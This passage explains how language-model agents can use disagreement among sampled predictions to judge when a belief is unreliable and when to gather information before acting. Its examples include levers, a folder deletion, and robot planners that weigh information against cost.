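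The agent should sample predictions about what a particular action will do rather than explanations of how the whole environment works. In the earlier example, the agent's three rules about the levers differed, but they all implied that pulling both would open the door. Samples may also match on almost everything yet differ on the one point that matters for the action. An agent about to delete a folder might describe the folder's contents the same way in all ten samples but say in only six that a backup exists. It can settle this in one step by listing the backups.

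Disagreement among samples is stronger evidence that a belief is unreliable than agreement is that it is reliable, because ten samples can miss a competing belief or all repeat the same mistake. Using a second model or rewording the question may help, but a new observation is better if the agent can get one safely.

Several planners can gather information before acting. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of checking a blind spot when its contents are uncertain, before choosing what to do next. The planner in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) weighs an action's expected reward against the information it would bring. In *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026), a robot looking for an object can move its camera, remove a cover, grasp something or defer.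 The planner's penalty is 0.004 or 0.005 for moving the camera and 0.160 for removing a cover, which strongly favors trying another view first. These planners use explicit probabilities, which could come from repeated samples of a language model but don't have to.

Disagreement is also more useful when results are slow or uninformative. An agent that emails a supplier may wait days for a reply. An agent that hears a click behind a pillar may learn little if a working lever and a broken one both click, because every rule then predicts the same sound and surprise is low whichever rule is true. If the agent's samples still disagree about whether the door is open, it has a reason to walk round the pillar and look.
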